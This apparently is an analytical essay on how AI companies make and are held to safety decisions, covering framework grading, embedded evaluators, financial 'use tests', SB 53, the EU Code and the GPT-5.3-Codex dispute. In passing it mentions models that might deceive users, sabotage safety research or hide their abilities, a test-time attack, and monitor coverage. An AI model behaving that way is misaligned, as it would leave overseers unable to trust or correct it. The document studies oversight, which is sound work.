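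What a company concedes is usually the safest part of an insider's story, because both sides then agree on it despite having opposite interests.

| Episode | What the company or executive accepts | What remains open | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard review, 2023 | Gennai changed the review before senior leaders saw it | Whether they knew the reviewers wanted to block the launch | Both drafts |
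| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft ran the test | Whether OpenAI's leaders knew that no review had taken place | Messages between the two companies |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Nothing specific; Altman rejects the charge that he misled people | What Kwon told Altman | Legal advice from the time |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | The tests took one "squeezed" week | Whether a longer test would have found more | The test plan and the results |
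| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers felt uneasy, and OpenAI launched anyway | How often such unease was a false alarm | Testers' comments on earlier updates |
| Monitoring emails, 2026 | OpenAI needed to improve its security faster | What executives did after replying | The full exchange and later changes to the tests |
| Preparedness team, 2026 | Separate specialists report to the head of safety | Who combines their assessments | Signed assessments |

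Companies hold nearly all of these records. They could also publish the number of formal objections staff raised before each launch, the number that led to a change and the number that managers overruled. A company that listens to its staff would benefit from publishing these figures, since leaks will otherwise make it look much like one that doesn't. Publication might lead managers to discourage formal objections, so the figures would be more credible if employees could file objections without asking a manager.

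## Outside audits and legal duties to follow one's own model

Outsiders seldom see a company's internal records, so they have mostly judged AI companies by their published rules, which anyone can read.

### Grading the rules

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so companies can dispute individual scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, though the youth of AI risk management may excuse some of the low scores.

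The gap was widest in governance, which covers who decides, who may object and who checks. A company that copied the best practices in this area would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear from the frameworks who had the final decision or a veto, though someone at these companies may well be able to stop a launch. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for internal audit.

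In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators that cover more than frameworks. They used public evidence and five companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On governance and accountability alone, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute asks OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also complains that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

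The two exercises place the same companies ahead, but they are not fully independent. The index uses the same four headings to assess frameworks as Stelling and colleagues did. Companies also score better on two of its indicators if they answered the institute's survey and endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. These two indicators are minor and probably didn't change any company's overall grade much.

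A high grade means that a company has written good rules, not that it follows them, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. If a framework forbids a launch until a safety committee has read the test results, a grader gives marks for that rule. Someone checking a launch decision would want to know when the results arrived, when the committee opened them, when the company booked the launch event, and whether anyone had a plan for a bad result.

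Grades based on companies' documents can also be too harsh. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although no published threshold required either decision, so a grader reading those documents would have given neither company credit.

### Reviewers who saw more

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to checking a decision. In a pilot review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. It also saw a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on similar material, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public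 version of its February report.

The internal critique is probably the most valuable of these documents. It lets a reviewer see which objections a company heard from its own staff and whether the final report answers them, which is what people still dispute about Google's review of Bard. But the model was already on sale, so even a very critical review could not have stopped the release. Readers also have to take METR's word for any conclusion that relies on documents they can't see.

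Outside testers often have limited access to a model before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, the paper proposed three levels of access so that companies and regulators could specify which one they meant.

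| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, white-box | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

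The differences matter most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator at AL1 who asks 200 times has an 18% chance of seeing it. An evaluator at AL2 who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it.

Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and someone at the company has to look after them. Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries could address most of these problems. They also warn that longer evaluations could interfere with release schedules, although an evaluation that can never delay a release is a weak check on it.

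### Evaluators with desks

Even AL3 gives outsiders access only to a model and not to the meetings about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model, and how staff respond to an alarm, can matter as much as the model itself. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's own testing.

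On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would host outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI made a similar promise. At the end of the month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic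 has removed too much. This is an improvement on METR's review in the spring, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish.

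Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its practices. Banks also host much larger teams of examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If a company neglected its evidence in five of 100 decisions, and the evaluators had time to examine ten of the 100 at random, they would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five.

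Outside auditors could do much better than random if employees told them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. This gives an employee whose objection has had no effect someone to tell besides a manager or a reporter, which may be more useful than the laptops.

METR has since used internal data and interviews to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate without such access. But the estimate concerns the pace of development, and a published account of how Anthropic decided on a particular release would be a tougher test of the arrangement.

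### The use test in banks and insurers

Financial supervisors can check how a firm uses its risk model without being invited. A bank that calculates its required capital with its own model must also use that model to run its business, a requirement known as the use test. To qualify, it must have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years. Insurers with their own capital models face a similar test under Solvency II, the EU's insurance law. They must show that the model is widely used and plays an important role in how they manage risk, make decisions and allocate capital.

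Suppose an insurer's model puts the cost of flood cover in one town at €300 a house. A supervisor can check whether underwriters start from that figure when they set prices, whether it affects how many houses they will insure, and whether directors can explain the model's main weaknesses. The best evidence that the insurer uses the model is business it turned down because of the results, since it is unlikely to give up revenue just to appear compliant.

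A test of whether an insurer uses its own model isn't hard to pass on paper. The underwriters could charge €220 because a competitor does, and a clerk could attach the model's report to the file afterwards. The board's minutes would record that the directors "noted" the results. A supervisor might catch this by comparing the date of the price with the date of the report, or by checking whether prices change when the model's estimates do.

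If the insurer instead adjusts the model until it produces €220, the dates and prices will look right, and only a comparison with actual flood claims will reveal the problem. German banks understated their borrowers' risk despite being subject to a use test.

Firms have reason to meet the use test because a supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model, after which the firm may need more capital. AI companies receive no comparable privilege for having a risk model, so regulators have nothing to withdraw. But regulators could still compare what a company tells them with how it behaves. A company would fail such a test if it reported that its AI model could not do a junior researcher's job but planned its recruitment on the assumption that it could.

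### What the AI laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice.

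| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess the risk? | Yes, by a method it chooses | Yes, by a process the Code sets out |
| Must it publish? | Yes, its framework, with redactions | Mostly it reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Must it give reasons for a release? | No | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Must it obey its own framework? | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |

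The two state laws come closest to a use test where they require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision" to release a model or use it extensively internally. A company could comply by putting the review on a meeting's agenda even if it had, in effect, already made that decision.

The Code goes further, requiring a signatory to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation fail, and how it decided to go ahead. Accident investigators usually have to reconstruct such reasoning from memories and e-mails. But the public won't normally see the full explanation, and a company that does not sign can try to show compliance with the AI Act another way.

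The penalties differ even more than the duties. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

Illinois legislators have favoured requiring developers to hire outside auditors. An audit could show the public whether a company followed its own framework, which publication alone does not. It would be much less useful if the auditor saw only the framework and the finished reports, because the insurer with the helpful clerk would pass such an audit too.

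Laws like these work best against a plain failure to publish, because outsiders can see that a report is missing without interpreting a framework or looking inside the company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. It had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", and it published a model card later in April. If Google's account is right, it may have used its risk model properly and only kept outsiders from checking. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it.

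### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

Establishing that a company broke a rule is much harder when the company and its accuser disagree about what the rule means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classed as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model that might deceive its users, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards before the release of any model that was High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.3-Codex didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work on its own for extended periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated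 California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The timing also looks bad, because OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence at any point in the previous ten months but explained the narrower meaning only when the broader one would have hindered a launch. That resembles raising a threshold after the result comes in, but the same thing would have happened if nobody had noticed that the sentence was badly drafted until it mattered. Drafts and e-mails from when OpenAI wrote the framework would show which explanation is right.

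Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated this model as lacking the ability despite the uncertainty, whereas in 2025, when it could not be sure about ChatGPT agent's biological abilities, it assumed the worst and added the safeguards.

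Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against whoever wrote it, but a company facing a fine could argue that the state must not punish it for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. I expect an ambiguous framework to be enforceable mainly when no reasonable reader could accept the company's interpretation, or when the company's own earlier documents contradict it.

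The fine would hardly matter. Suppose the extra safeguards would have delayed the launch by a month and cost $30 million. If the company saw a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine would be $200,000. If SB 53 deters a company from breaking its own rules, it is more likely because the company fears embarrassment and having to hand over documents.

### Whether binding rules get weaker

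The dispute also gives lawyers a reason to remove clear commitments from the next framework. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describing SB 53 as little more than a duty to adopt a plan of one's choice, change it as needed and not violate it or lie about it. Under such a law, a company takes on more legal risk by making more precise promises. If it promises outside testers 20 working days and gives them 19, it has broken its rule, but if it promises "appropriate" time and gives them five, it may not have.

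Some evidence suggests that frameworks have become weaker. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that softened commitments without a clear justification, and most companies kept phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The Future of Life Institute reported that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, not the law. Some of the softening Stelling and colleagues found also happened before the law took effect.

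The institute also found that companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Companies may be both writing more and promising less. A law can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code does to some extent. SB 53 relies on publicity instead. A company can still weaken its promises, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days, along with a justification that people can later compare with events.

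### Limits that bind rivals too

Companies' second objection to strict rules is that a cautious company falls behind while its rivals carry on. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

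Both companies paused despite the cost, so they could evidently bear it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although his essay contained other news that investors may have liked. But a company that will pause for six weeks may not pause for a year, and in the race models a single careful developer does little to reduce the danger.

Both companies proposed shared limits on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. In an accompanying essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, beginning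 with the ability to monitor what its models are doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from being put at a disadvantage.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p₁* to *p_N* to the *N* words that actually came next, then:

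perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and the measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, and has decided to publish its own progress.

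However, perplexity is a poor measure of danger. Developers give a model many of its practical skills, including hacking, in later training that rewards it for completing tasks, and this need not improve its prediction of ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity limit could focus on that later training and stay under the limit while its model became much more dangerous. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect most of the danger.

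Amodei wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing. Under his proposal, as reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, and again before they use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. After a large jump in ability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. Authorities could block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities.

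Either proposal would make it less likely that a rival causes the harm anyway, which would weaken the excuse for accepting more risk. Altman calls his a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. The most important detail is who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Altman has not settled this, while Amodei assigns the decision to public authorities. Both men run companies near the frontier of AI development, which might benefit from rules that slow everyone down. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic speeds up the race by leading it in order to set an example, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

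Governments can already stop some releases. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export-control rules in June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Amodei's proposal would have authorities follow clear procedures when they block a model. Companies could then work out before a launch which test results would stop it, and outsiders could check whether the authority had followed its own rules.
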